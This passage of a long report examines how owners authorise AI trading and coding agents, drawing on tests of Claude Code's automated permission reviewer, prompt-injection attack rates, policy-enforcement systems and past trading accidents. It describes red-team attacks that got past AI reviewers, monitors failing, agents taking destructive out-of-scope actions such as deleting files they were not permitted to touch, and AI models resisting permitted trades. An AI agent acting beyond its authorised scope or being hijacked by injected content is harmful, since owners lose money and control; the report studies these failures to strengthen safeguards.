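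The reviewer also offers little protection against the user's own bad instructions. *Ajar* (2026), an independent comparison of defences for agents, found that auto mode allowed every call in its test when the instruction came in the user's message. An owner who tells an agent to put everything into company B would need a fixed limit on that holding as protection.

### Tests against attackers

Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI safety, attack the reviewer for two weeks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about the user's project and clearer rules on sharing data. Across all the attacks, including some that Anthropic never saw, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

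On the unseen attacks, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test whether hostile content could take control of an agent. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts on each model, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Claude models with no reviewer, so there were almost no successful attacks for the reviewer to stop.

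Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's own automated reviewer, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer. For payments, even the lower rate would be far too high without a spending limit, since an agent that faced 100 such attacks would obey about six.

### Why another test found that the reviewer missed 81%

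Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained a very different result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The requests asked Claude Code to cancel computing jobs, restart services, or delete old files or branches (separate versions of a project's code). Each request had a fixed list of items the agent was allowed to change, and there were also very similar items it had to leave alone.

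The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 affected something outside the permitted list. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81%). More than a third of the 253 changes were file edits inside the project, which skip the reviewer by design. Among the changes it checked, the reviewer missed 70% of the unpermitted ones and blocked 32% of the permitted ones. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely in auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks.

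Some of the edited files held the list of jobs or stored items, so changing a file had the same effect as running a command. Likewise, if a trading agent can edit the file that lists its permitted shares, checking its orders against that list gives little protection.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the tasks with newer versions of three coding agents. The automated reviewers let through 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. They also blocked many permitted actions. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of permitted ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

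The main reason was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three agents, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of projects. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but that limit wasn't in the request.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent could change. When the reviewers judged the same actions again, they missed 8–26% of the out-of-scope actions, down from 67–92%, and blocked fewer permitted actions.

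| Test of Claude Code's reviewer | Bad actions allowed | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real cases | 17% | 0.4%, in a separate test |
| Apollo's attacks, after the improvements | 7% | Not reported |
| Ji and colleagues, all changes | 81% | 20% |
| Ji and colleagues, only changes the reviewer saw | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues, original requests | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, permitted scope stated | 8% | 2% |

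The 7% and 81% figures therefore measure different things. Apollo's attacks were malicious, while in AmPermBench the reviewer had to tell a permitted item from a nearly identical one, often without the rule that separated them. Ji and colleagues also counted changes that the reviewer never saw. Even so, the benchmark's requests resemble the way people talk, and if a request didn't make clear whose files to delete, a careful assistant would ask.

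The last two rows are based on only 24 bad actions. With the original requests, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 in three runs, so the 54% is imprecise. This variation between runs is too small to explain the drop to two misses when the scope was clear.

Using a stronger reviewing model did not reliably make up for unclear scope. It did not improve results for Codex or Qwen Code. In Claude Code it cut misses from ten to one, but only because the new model refused to answer any of the difficult cases and the software treated each refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

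When the agents redid the tasks with the clearer requests, none attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Writing down the limits prevented the mistakes, so no reviewer had to catch them. For a trading agent, a sentence setting these limits might be "trade only A and B, in this account, to keep the two holdings equal". Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, so nothing was missing. A real owner's sentence would probably work less well.

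Codex's reviewer rates both whether the user authorised an action and how risky it is. Even in a run where the scope was clearly stated, it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky. A trading reviewer that worked this way might allow a small unauthorised purchase because it could do little harm, and then allow it again the next day.

Some reviewers also lacked facts about the item affected. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while its owner's name appears in an earlier search result. In a separate test using a common reviewing procedure, reviewers that were given the scope but not those results missed 60% of the wrong cancellations, compared with 4% when they were given the results too. Anthropic hides such results from its reviewer because they may contain hostile text, but a trading system can avoid most of that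 danger by sending its reviewer a few figures directly from the broker, such as holdings, cash and open orders.

### Sorting actions into categories

A rule such as "never spend money" works only if the software can identify which actions spend money. Agents act through *tools*, which are functions for tasks such as sending an email or placing an order, and new tools often come with only a name and a short description. Yan built software that uses a language model to sort tools into categories based on these descriptions, then tested it on 120 tools that three people had also labelled.

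Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category. The software failed to block 14% of the tools in the forbidden category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. When it sent low-confidence cases to the user, 11% of the forbidden tools still got through without review, and unnecessary interruptions or blocks rose to 7%. The gain was small because only three of the 120 tools fell below the model's confidence threshold, so the user wasn't asked about most of its mistakes.

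The model was also inconsistent. Yan had it classify ten difficult tools ten times each. Five received different action labels from one run to the next, although the labels for ten clear tools never changed. Yan concludes that the software is "not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own".

The test deliberately included many ambiguous tools, so the error rate should be lower for a typical set. A broker may offer an agent only a few dozen tools, and a person could label all of them in an afternoon. That would remove most of the problem, as long as new tools stay blocked until someone labels them. Labels for whole tools are still crude, because an order for 30 shares gets the same label as an order for 300.

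People may also disagree about which actions are risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, who labelled the 125 coding actions from the fatigue simulation. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Real people might agree more or less than the simulated reviewers did.

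This kind of disagreement makes any single miss rate harder to interpret. Turan alone labelled the 125 actions, and the majority view of the three simulated reviewers matched those labels only 74% of the time. Measured against Turan's labels, the software that scored the actions could catch every dangerous one only by escalating almost all the safe ones too. A stronger model did only slightly better.

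Some questions about trades have clear answers, such as whether an order is for a permitted share or brings two holdings closer together, but whether a trade is too risky depends on the owner. A retired person and a 25-year-old could reasonably want different answers from the same reviewer, so each should set their own limits instead of relying on the reviewer to judge risk.

### What policy languages guarantee

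A *policy language* lets someone write limits as exact rules that ordinary software can enforce. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), each rule names a tool and the values the agent may give it. A trading rule might allow the "buy" tool only for A or B and only up to $700. The software blocks any call that no rule allows, whatever the agent's reasons.

Progent also lets a language model update the rules as the agent learns more about its task. A separate logic program then compares the old and new rules. If the new rules allow only actions that the old ones allowed, they take effect at once. Otherwise, they need approval. The model could cut the $700 limit to $500 without approval, but would need approval to raise it to $900 or add company C.

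Progent guarantees that an agent's permissions never grow without approval, even if an attacker misleads the model that writes updates to them. It cut the success rate of simulated attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% in one set of tests and from 70.3% to 3.9% in another. In the first set, only 6% of the updates needed approval.

The guarantee doesn't cover the starting rules, which a language model also writes from the user's request. If the model misreads "$700" as "$7,000", the software will enforce the $7,000 limit. The guarantee also doesn't settle who approves an expansion. Shi and colleagues let the system refuse all expansions, accept them all or send them to a person. Accepting them all removes the protection, and sending them to a person brings back the problem of careless approval. An owner could write the starting rules by hand and refuse every expansion during trading hours.

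Rules about single calls also miss the harmful combinations that Armesto and Kolb describe. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Progent as controlling one call at a time and presents a language, FORGE, whose rules can refer to earlier events and to other agents' actions. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, similarly separates actions that are always forbidden from those that depend on what the agent has already done and what the user asked for, and proposes that the system postpone an action if the context is unclear.

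For example, an agent may have permission to read its owner's email and to buy shares in company A. If it reads A's unpublished results and then buys the shares, each step is within its limits, but the combination could be illegal insider dealing. A rule could block trades in a company after the agent reads confidential material about it, but someone has to foresee the problem and the software has to recognise the material. Errico's paper is a specification and does not measure how often such checks would succeed.

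Large organisations also have to combine limits from several sources. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for doing so that always keep the stricter requirement. If a firm permits trading in shares A, B and C, and a team permits B, C and D, the team's agent may trade only B and C. If that agent has $700 left to spend and passes work to a second agent with a $2,000 limit, the second agent may spend at most $700. Any approval requirement also passes to the second agent.

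The method also aims to stop an agent from using up its budget before it has produced anything useful. As the money runs down, the system permits only actions that lead to a saved result. A trading version could refuse to start a sale unless enough of the day's limit remained for the matching purchase.

In Tripathi and colleagues' evaluation, agents completed 86.9% of their tasks, and the system intervened in 94.8% of events that broke a policy. It did not intervene in the other 5.2%. A proof about how limits combine doesn't ensure that a running system recognises every violation. Breaches of a simple dollar cap are easy to recognise as long as the software has the right figures.

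### Trading agents with false information

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested how trading agents behave when they have the wrong figures. They gave two kinds of agent $5,000 each and replayed a month of real prices for about 100 large US shares. One kind chose its own steps, and the other followed a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and order. In one test, the agents saw false figures for their holdings, but a separate record of their trades stayed correct.

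The agent that chose its own steps kept buying one company's shares because it saw a holding of zero however many it bought. Its largest holding reached 63% of the account, compared with 39% in the normal run. Prices rose that month, so it made 9.8% instead of 7.8%, and an owner who looked only at profits would have thought it was doing well.

The other agent saw a holding that never shrank, so it kept selling. Once it had no shares left, it was selling short, which means selling borrowed shares and losing money if the price rises. Its average position grew to 647% of its capital, compared with 21% in the normal run. It lost about 61% of its money and finished with $1,928.82.

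A limit based on the agent's own figures would not have stopped either of them. Suppose an agent holds 100 shares and a rule forbids it to sell more than it has. It sells 50, then another 50, but its records still show 100. A rule that uses those records would allow a third sale, while one that uses the broker's records would block it because the agent has no shares left.

The same applies to purchases and cash. Suppose an owner allows at most $2,000 in one share and the agent buys $500 at a time. Software that checks each order against the broker's records will stop the fifth, assuming the price hasn't changed. If the records always show zero, the software will never stop these orders. As with any cumulative limit, the broker's figure should include open orders.

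False figures can arise without an attacker, for example when a message about a filled order fails to arrive or a program reads an old file. The agent can also lose track of what it holds. In another of the tests, which used false prices, an agent still counted nine Apple shares among its holdings the day after selling them.

Checking an agent's cash and holdings doesn't protect it from bad information about the market. The agent that chose its own steps made 11.6% in the month with genuine news and 5.3% with false news. Its orders in the run with false news were real trades in permitted shares, so the check would have found nothing wrong. A limit on each holding would still have reduced the damage from a false story, because the agent at one point in that run had 77% of its money in a single share.

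Each result comes from one month of past prices, when shares did well, and leaves out trading fees. The percentages would differ in another period, but the case for using the broker's records doesn't depend on them, because a limit can't catch an error that also changes the figure it checks.

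## Usage records and surveys of agents at work

Records of ordinary use show whether people choose to approve every action or set rules, a choice that researchers made for participants in the experiments. The most detailed records come from Anthropic's Claude Code, so they describe programmers rather than investors, and Anthropic decided which figures to publish.

### From approving to interrupting

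Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's models. At the time, Claude Code asked its user to approve each action by default, but users could switch to full auto-approval, under which the agent never asked. This is close to logging alone, except that a user who is watching can interrupt. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

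Anthropic found that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop reviewing each action and intervene only when needed. In Mills's terms, they change from approvers into observers. This could be a sensible choice for users who have learned what the agent does well.

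A competing explanation is that users are tired of approval prompts. Anthropic's article on building auto mode says that constant clicking leads to approval fatigue and that some users respond by disabling every prompt. Fatigued users would have the same setting as watchful ones but would miss mistakes that watchful users would notice.

The rise in interruptions supports Anthropic's first explanation less strongly than it seems to, because someone who approves each action can refuse at the prompt and has less need to interrupt. Suppose a turn contains three prompts and the user refuses 3% of prompts, the rate Anthropic later published. They will refuse something in about 9% of turns without interrupting. If they then turn the prompts off and interrupt 9% of turns, they are stepping in no more often than before. People also interrupt because they have changed their minds, and the interruption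 rate doesn't show how often they stopped something harmful.

Each explanation may be right for a different kind of work. The median turn lasted 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch an agent for that long.

The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. According to Anthropic, the auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. The study appeared in February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These people may have disliked approval prompts from the start. Anthropic adds that some of the increase in auto-approval may come from people adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it.

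Monitoring is less useful for a trading agent because orders can fill before the owner steps in. An owner who switches from approving orders to monitoring them therefore still needs a cumulative limit.

### Single commands and whole plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. *The human in the loop illusion*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, gave an earlier approval rate of 93%. The rate may have risen because the agent improved or because users read the prompts less carefully.

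Users refuse about 30 of every 1,000 prompts. Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't establish this. If ten of the 1,000 commands were harmful, the 30 refusals could include all ten or none. The experiment with paid testers, who missed most dangerous commands, is much better evidence of careless approval.

Anthropic also says that people scrutinise plans more than single commands. They probably do, because a plan is written in ordinary language and arrives before the work begins. But a plan also covers much more work than a single command, so people might reject plans more often because each one contains more to object to. If users refuse 3% of prompts, each independently of the others, a task with 16 prompts has a 39% chance of at least one refusal. People can also reject a plan to ask for a different approach, so the plan rejection rate doesn't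 measure how often they catch problems.

Even so, the figures support asking owners to approve one plan for a set of orders rather than each order separately. An owner who would object to something in the set could do so after reading the plan, and software could then check that each order matches the approved plan.

### Rules that permit almost everything

Many users had already found ways to avoid prompts for single commands. Anthropic's August announcement gives three measures:

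| Way of avoiding prompts | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Writing a rule that allows some shell commands without asking | 49.5% of active command-line users, as of June 2026 |
| Ever bypassing all permission checks, or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% of users |
| Starting with all permission checks bypassed | 25% of interactive sessions |

The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. In principle, these rules set pre-authorised limits, but many restrict very little. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts a general-purpose programming tool such as Python. The second kind is almost as broad, because the agent can write and run a Python program that does nearly anything.

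Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. In the first case, almost everyone who wrote a rule had removed nearly all limits on shell commands. In the second, about half of those who wrote a rule had done so, which is roughly a quarter of all active users.

People may not realise how much they are allowing an agent to do. A programmer who is tired of approving the same Python test may allow all Python commands, because a narrower rule takes more thought and might fail the next time a file name changes. The owner of a trading agent could make the same mistake by allowing it to "run my rebalancing strategy" without asking for approval. If the agent can also edit the strategy, the rule lets it make any trade.

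In auto mode, Claude Code ignores allow-rules broad enough to permit any program but still applies narrower ones. A broker could similarly require every standing permission to specify the permitted shares, a maximum amount and an expiry date.

The sessions that start with every check bypassed are harder to judge. Some users may have run the agent in an isolated environment where it could do little damage, which would be reasonable, but Anthropic doesn't say how many did. Others may have wanted to work faster. Among business customers that adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), although the most productive programmers may have been the first to adopt it. One of those customers, the payroll company Gusto, said permission fatigue had been pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks entirely.

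A programmer who finishes 25% more changes has usually achieved more, but a similar rise in the number of trades would be of doubtful benefit because it may only increase trading costs.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm under manual approval with the harm under automated review. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file would score 0 for severity, and deleting rows from a company's live database would score 7.

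Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action with a severity of at least 7 that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems also flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and 63 in each involved serious unrequested harm. If the systems flagged all 63 harmful manual sessions and 937 harmless ones, the manual rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged all 63 harmful auto-mode sessions and 2,562 harmless ones, the auto-mode rate would be 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. This could happen if the systems tended to flag sessions in which the automated reviewer had just blocked something. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in either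 group, so it is also impossible to tell how much of the gap could be chance.

Auto mode was optional in those months, so users weren't randomly assigned to a mode either. People who switched it on may have been more skilled or had safer projects. They may also have used it for long, ambitious tasks, which could bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Users in the manual approval group may not have seen every command, since about half of command-line users had allow-rules, and some of the harm in that group may have come from those rules.

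In earlier tests, Anthropic found that the automated reviewer usually missed an action because it wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. The grader is also a model and could easily make the same mistake. It would then record the action as requested and leave it out of the 2.4%. Anthropic reports no check by human graders, who could have scored a sample of sessions without knowing which mode each had used.

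The comparison shows that serious unrequested harm got past manual approval in real work, but it can't establish that automated review more than halves the risk. Automated review also did better in the experiment on paid testers, and by a much larger margin. People there missed nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the automated reviewer did.

### How many people use trading agents

Brokers have much less experience to report. They had been connecting AI agents to their platforms for only about six months when Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* appeared. The largest public figure for adoption comes from Robinhood itself. In its second-quarter results, Robinhood (2026) said that "nearly 100 thousand customers" had opened agentic trading accounts, which held over $100 million. On the earnings call later that day, the chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said that over 100,000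 people had done so, according to a transcript of the call.

Either way, this was about 0.35% of Robinhood's 28.4 million funded customers. The figure counts accounts opened, so it includes people who connected an agent once and never let it trade.

The accounts held about $1,000 each on average, compared with about $13,000 for all Robinhood customers. Tenev said on the call that customers typically put in a relatively small amount and then link their agent. This suggests that many of them rely mainly on the balance to limit what the agent can spend, whatever approvals they require.

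The total held in agentic accounts had grown to over $250 million by late October, Tenev said, according to a Chinese-language transcript, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That was about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform. Without a new customer count, it is impossible to tell whether more people had joined or the same people had trusted their agents with more money.

Tenev also said on the July call that the AI models sometimes resisted trading, and that customers had to work hard to get them to do what they wanted. Nobody had designed this resistance as a safeguard, and Robinhood was trying to remove it. Doing so is reasonable when the owner really wants the trade, but it also removes a pause in which the owner might have reconsidered.

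None of these figures shows how many customers approve each trade, and no broker appears to have published that number or the share of proposed trades that customers refuse. Claude Code's figures are a poor substitute because investors can lose their own money, which may make them more careful. Most investors also place orders far less often than programmers run commands, so they have less reason to turn approvals off.

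### What professionals say they would allow

Professional traders interviewed for *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, November 2026) were sceptical of giving agents full control. They expected people to keep jobs in trading for some time, citing the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders know their work well, but they have an obvious interest in this answer. The interviews concern whether agents will replace traders, so they don't show how large an order a trader would let an agent place without asking.

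In Risk.net's *AI could shrink trader roles*, managers at DekaBank and BNP Paribas's asset management business see hedging, bond markets and the management of risk positions as ready for automation. The article describes a choice between keeping ten traders and replacing them with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager to supervise.

Under that staffing plan, the risk manager could not approve every order at most trading desks. At two minutes per order, a risk manager doing nothing else could review fewer than four orders an hour from each of the eight agents. The agents would have to work mainly within limits, with the risk manager watching them and handling exceptions.

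Surveys of firms give a broader picture but reveal little about what agents are authorised to do. In a survey reported in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026), nearly half of the firms regularly used generative AI, but that could include firms that used a model only to summarise research. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, July 2026) reports that large US banks have gone further and started to use agents for work in trading, treasury and wealth management, though an agent that works in trading doesn't necessarily have permission to trade. *Adoption with caution*, WatersTechnology's account of a discussion among industry leaders, reports their consensus that fully autonomous behaviour is "nowhere near production-ready".

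Expectations for the next few years are much higher. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 81% of industry respondents said that agentic AI would be "meaningfully achieved" by 2030. But more than half of those surveyed spend under $100,000 a year on AI yet report high maturity in generative and agentic AI, so some probably count fairly simple tools as agents.

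A more useful survey would ask about specific actions, as Shimizu and colleagues did for purchases. It could ask traders whether an agent may send a $50,000 order in a familiar share without approval, then vary the size, the share and the time of day. The answers still might not predict behaviour. In Yan's experiment, people often approved the kinds of action they had earlier said an assistant should never take.

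### Figures that brokers could publish

There is very little public evidence on how people authorise agents in live trading. Brokers could publish more without revealing any customer's trades, because the most useful figures are totals and averages.

| Figure | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Share of accounts with approval on, when opened and six months later | Whether owners turn approvals off as they gain experience |
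| Share of proposed orders that owners approve, reduce, refuse or leave unanswered, by order size | Which orders are worth asking about |
| Time from request to decision, including the slowest 5% | How much delay approval adds |
| Typical limits as a share of the balance, and how often they block an order | Whether owners' limits restrict anything |
| Share of deliberately wrong test orders that owners stop | The catch rate |
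| Mistaken orders and resulting losses per 1,000 orders, under each setting | Which losses each mode prevents |

The catch rate would be the most valuable figure, and it would be cheap to measure with fake orders. Showing one fake order to each of 1,000 customers who had agreed to take part would give the average catch rate to within about three percentage points.

Brokers may not want to publish the results. Trading produced $776 million of Robinhood's $1.31 billion revenue in the second quarter, and a customer who must approve every trade will probably trade less. Regulators could ask brokers for the results, as they already ask for figures on some other parts of a broker's business.

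Comparing losses under each setting would raise the same problem as Anthropic's flagged sessions, because cautious owners are more likely to keep approvals on. Robinhood may be able to avoid this, because in November only some of its customers had approvals for outside agents. If the order in which customers received the feature was unrelated to how they traded, Robinhood could compare the two groups over the same weeks to see whether the option to approve trades reduced mistakes.

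## Trading accidents and what each control did

Brokers publish very little about agents' mistakes, but regulators have investigated several trading accidents in detail. The best-documented ones happened before brokers offered AI agents, so they provide evidence about approval, limits and monitoring rather than about AI. An agent's orders would still go through many of the same controls.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

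On the morning of 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, Citigroup's London trading company received a request to sell futures on a worldwide share index. To offset part of the risk, a trader planned to sell $58 million of European shares as a basket, a group of shares traded together with one order for each. Two regulators later published minute-by-minute accounts, the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA, or Prudential Regulation Authority, is the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms.

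At 08:54 the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of the index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created orders with a notional value of $444 billion, spread across 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader then checked the size of the basket in one field on the screen. This field normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index's price, but the price feed was down and the software used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, as the trader expected. Other fields showed the true total, but the trader didn't check them.

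At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and clicked the first without reading the whole list. The hard blocks still cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. Another pop-up then showed the total for the remaining 291 orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

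Seven of these orders went no further because data was missing or a market was closed for the holiday. At 08:56:40 the other 284 began to reach an algorithm that spreads sales over the day. Within six seconds, a monitoring screen showed an alert for each, but nobody acted. As the algorithm sold, four automatic controls suspended 242 of the orders. An index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes.

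At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The screen showed a negative exposure of $800 million and growing quickly, when it should have shown a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 09:10:30, about 14 minutes after the selling began. A monitoring team sent its first email about the problem at 09:31.

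| What happened to the $444bn | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hard limits on single shares cancelled the orders | $248bn |
| Missing data or a closed market stopped the orders | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspended the orders during trading | $163bn |
| The trader cancelled the rest | $24.6bn |
| Citigroup sold the shares | $1.4bn |

Citigroup lost $48 million, about 3.4% of the value of the shares it sold. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million for failures in its trading controls, both after a 30% discount for settling.

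### Why approval stopped nothing

The trader approved the basket after checking its value, again after the warnings and a third time after seeing the total. The software required all three approvals, so this was enforced runtime approval, but it didn't stop any of the orders.

Poor design explains much of this. The pop-up mixed hard and soft blocks in one long list, and the most useful warning was at the bottom. It concerned the total value of the basket, which was far above a soft limit of $100 million, but because of the missing price it said only "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". ("Wave notional" is Citigroup's term for the basket's total value.)

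Traders were also used to dismissing these pop-ups. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk had closed one that turned out to matter, and explained that traders often saw it because of problems with market data. That year, internal auditors had found that managers weren't checking whether traders' overrides were appropriate. The traders' habit fits the experimental evidence that people stop reading prompts that are usually harmless.

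It is harder to explain why the trader accepted the last pop-up, which showed the correct total, about 3,400 times the intended sale, in a short table. The FCA doesn't give a reason. Clear information evidently isn't always enough to prevent a mistake, especially when someone has just checked the order and believes it is right.

A person made the original error, but an AI agent could also confuse dollars with units. The person approving the agent's order might be more likely to question it than a trader checking their own work. However, an owner who had asked for a $58 million sale would expect to see 58 million, and would have no reason to object if the approval screen took its figure from the same faulty field. The software should calculate the total separately and refuse to continue without a valid price.

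### The limit that New York already had

Citigroup's hard limits in London applied to each stock separately. The software cancelled any order for a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares, but a basket of 349 stocks could pass the dollar limit with a total value of up to $698 billion.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since May 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that a limit of this kind would have prevented the accident. A hard limit based on how much of each share normally trades in a day would also have prevented it. Citigroup already blocked orders above 95% of that volume if traders sent them straight to the market, but not if they used the algorithm.

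Citigroup added both limits in London on 13 May. The $4 billion limit would still allow a large error on a $58 million sale. If the trader had entered 60 times the intended amount, the basket would have been worth about $3.5 billion and stayed under the limit, despite being more than twice what Citigroup actually sold on 2 May. A limit for a whole desk has to allow its largest legitimate trades. An agent's pre-authorised limits can be much tighter if they cover one task, such as selling at most $60 million of European shares that morning.

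Limits can also become too loose over time. One of the four automatic controls suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and didn't review it until after the accident. At 15%, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. An expiry date on the temporary threshold would have forced somebody to look at it again.

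In another part of the business, traders made about 985 changes in 14 months to the maximum size in a system for quoting prices to clients, without the required approval. The PRA found that they didn't know they needed it. Only 31 of the changes were increases, but a limit that traders can raise themselves offers little more protection than a soft block.

Blocking an order can cause a loss too. In May 2018 a client wanted to move a holding to Citigroup, which had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each was above its €20 million limit. Citigroup's staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two and bought 2 million shares before the market closed. They didn't notice the rejected sale until after the close. The purchase had pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The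 rebalancing agent could lose money in a similar way if its software blocked only one of its two orders.

### Why the monitoring teams were late

The staff who normally monitored these orders were on leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the selling began. The covering desk, which usually dealt with orders from outside clients, didn't pass on the 284 alerts. While prices fell, its staff phoned trading desks and searched the news for the cause, not realising that their own firm was responsible.

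A separate team watched for signs of disorderly markets, but its software hid 226 of the 234 suspension alerts. This team sent the email at 09:31 and, when nobody replied, followed up four hours later.

The delay would have cost far more if the algorithm had sent everything to the market at once. It spread the sales over the day, which is normally done to get a better price but here also acted as a rate limit. Citigroup sold about $100 million of shares a minute on average, so cancelling the basket one minute after the alerts would have avoided more than 90% of the sales.

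Monitoring had failed in a different way in May 2021. A software bug at Citigroup switched off the check for duplicate orders, and the monitoring staff received no alerts because their alerts relied on that check. An exchange noticed that Citigroup was sending about 600 orders a second for a single share. Citigroup had generated more than a million orders by the time it stopped them. An agent's alerts, like its limits, should use the broker's records.

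### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a fault in its order router. The router divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that a technician updating the router missed one of its eight servers, leaving old code there that no longer detected when an order was complete. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and the router bought 100 at a time, it should have stopped after ten purchases, but the old code kept buying.

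In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and $3.15 billion of short positions.

The trades happened too fast for anyone to approve them individually. Knight checked orders before they reached the router but had too few checks on its output. For example, no control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

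Knight's unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have tripped almost immediately. Like Citigroup, Knight had a suitable control elsewhere in the firm, where one trading group had strategies that shut down automatically if they lost too much.

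Knight relied on people watching a risk screen rather than on automatic limits. The screen sent no alerts and didn't show the limits, so staff had to know them already. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building when the market opened, but the account held trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly find the cause.

Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error, "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the name of the old code. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Someone who had understood the first emails would have had almost an hour and a half to fix the fault before trading began.

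Staff then made the problem worse. Suspecting the new code, they removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code there as well. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting the router before looking for the cause would have been safer. For the owner of a trading agent, the equivalent is cutting off the agent's access to the account before trying to correct its instructions.

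The SEC also found that a check by a second technician could have prevented the accident. Having one person approve one software change is far more practical than approving 4 million trades.

### The five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash

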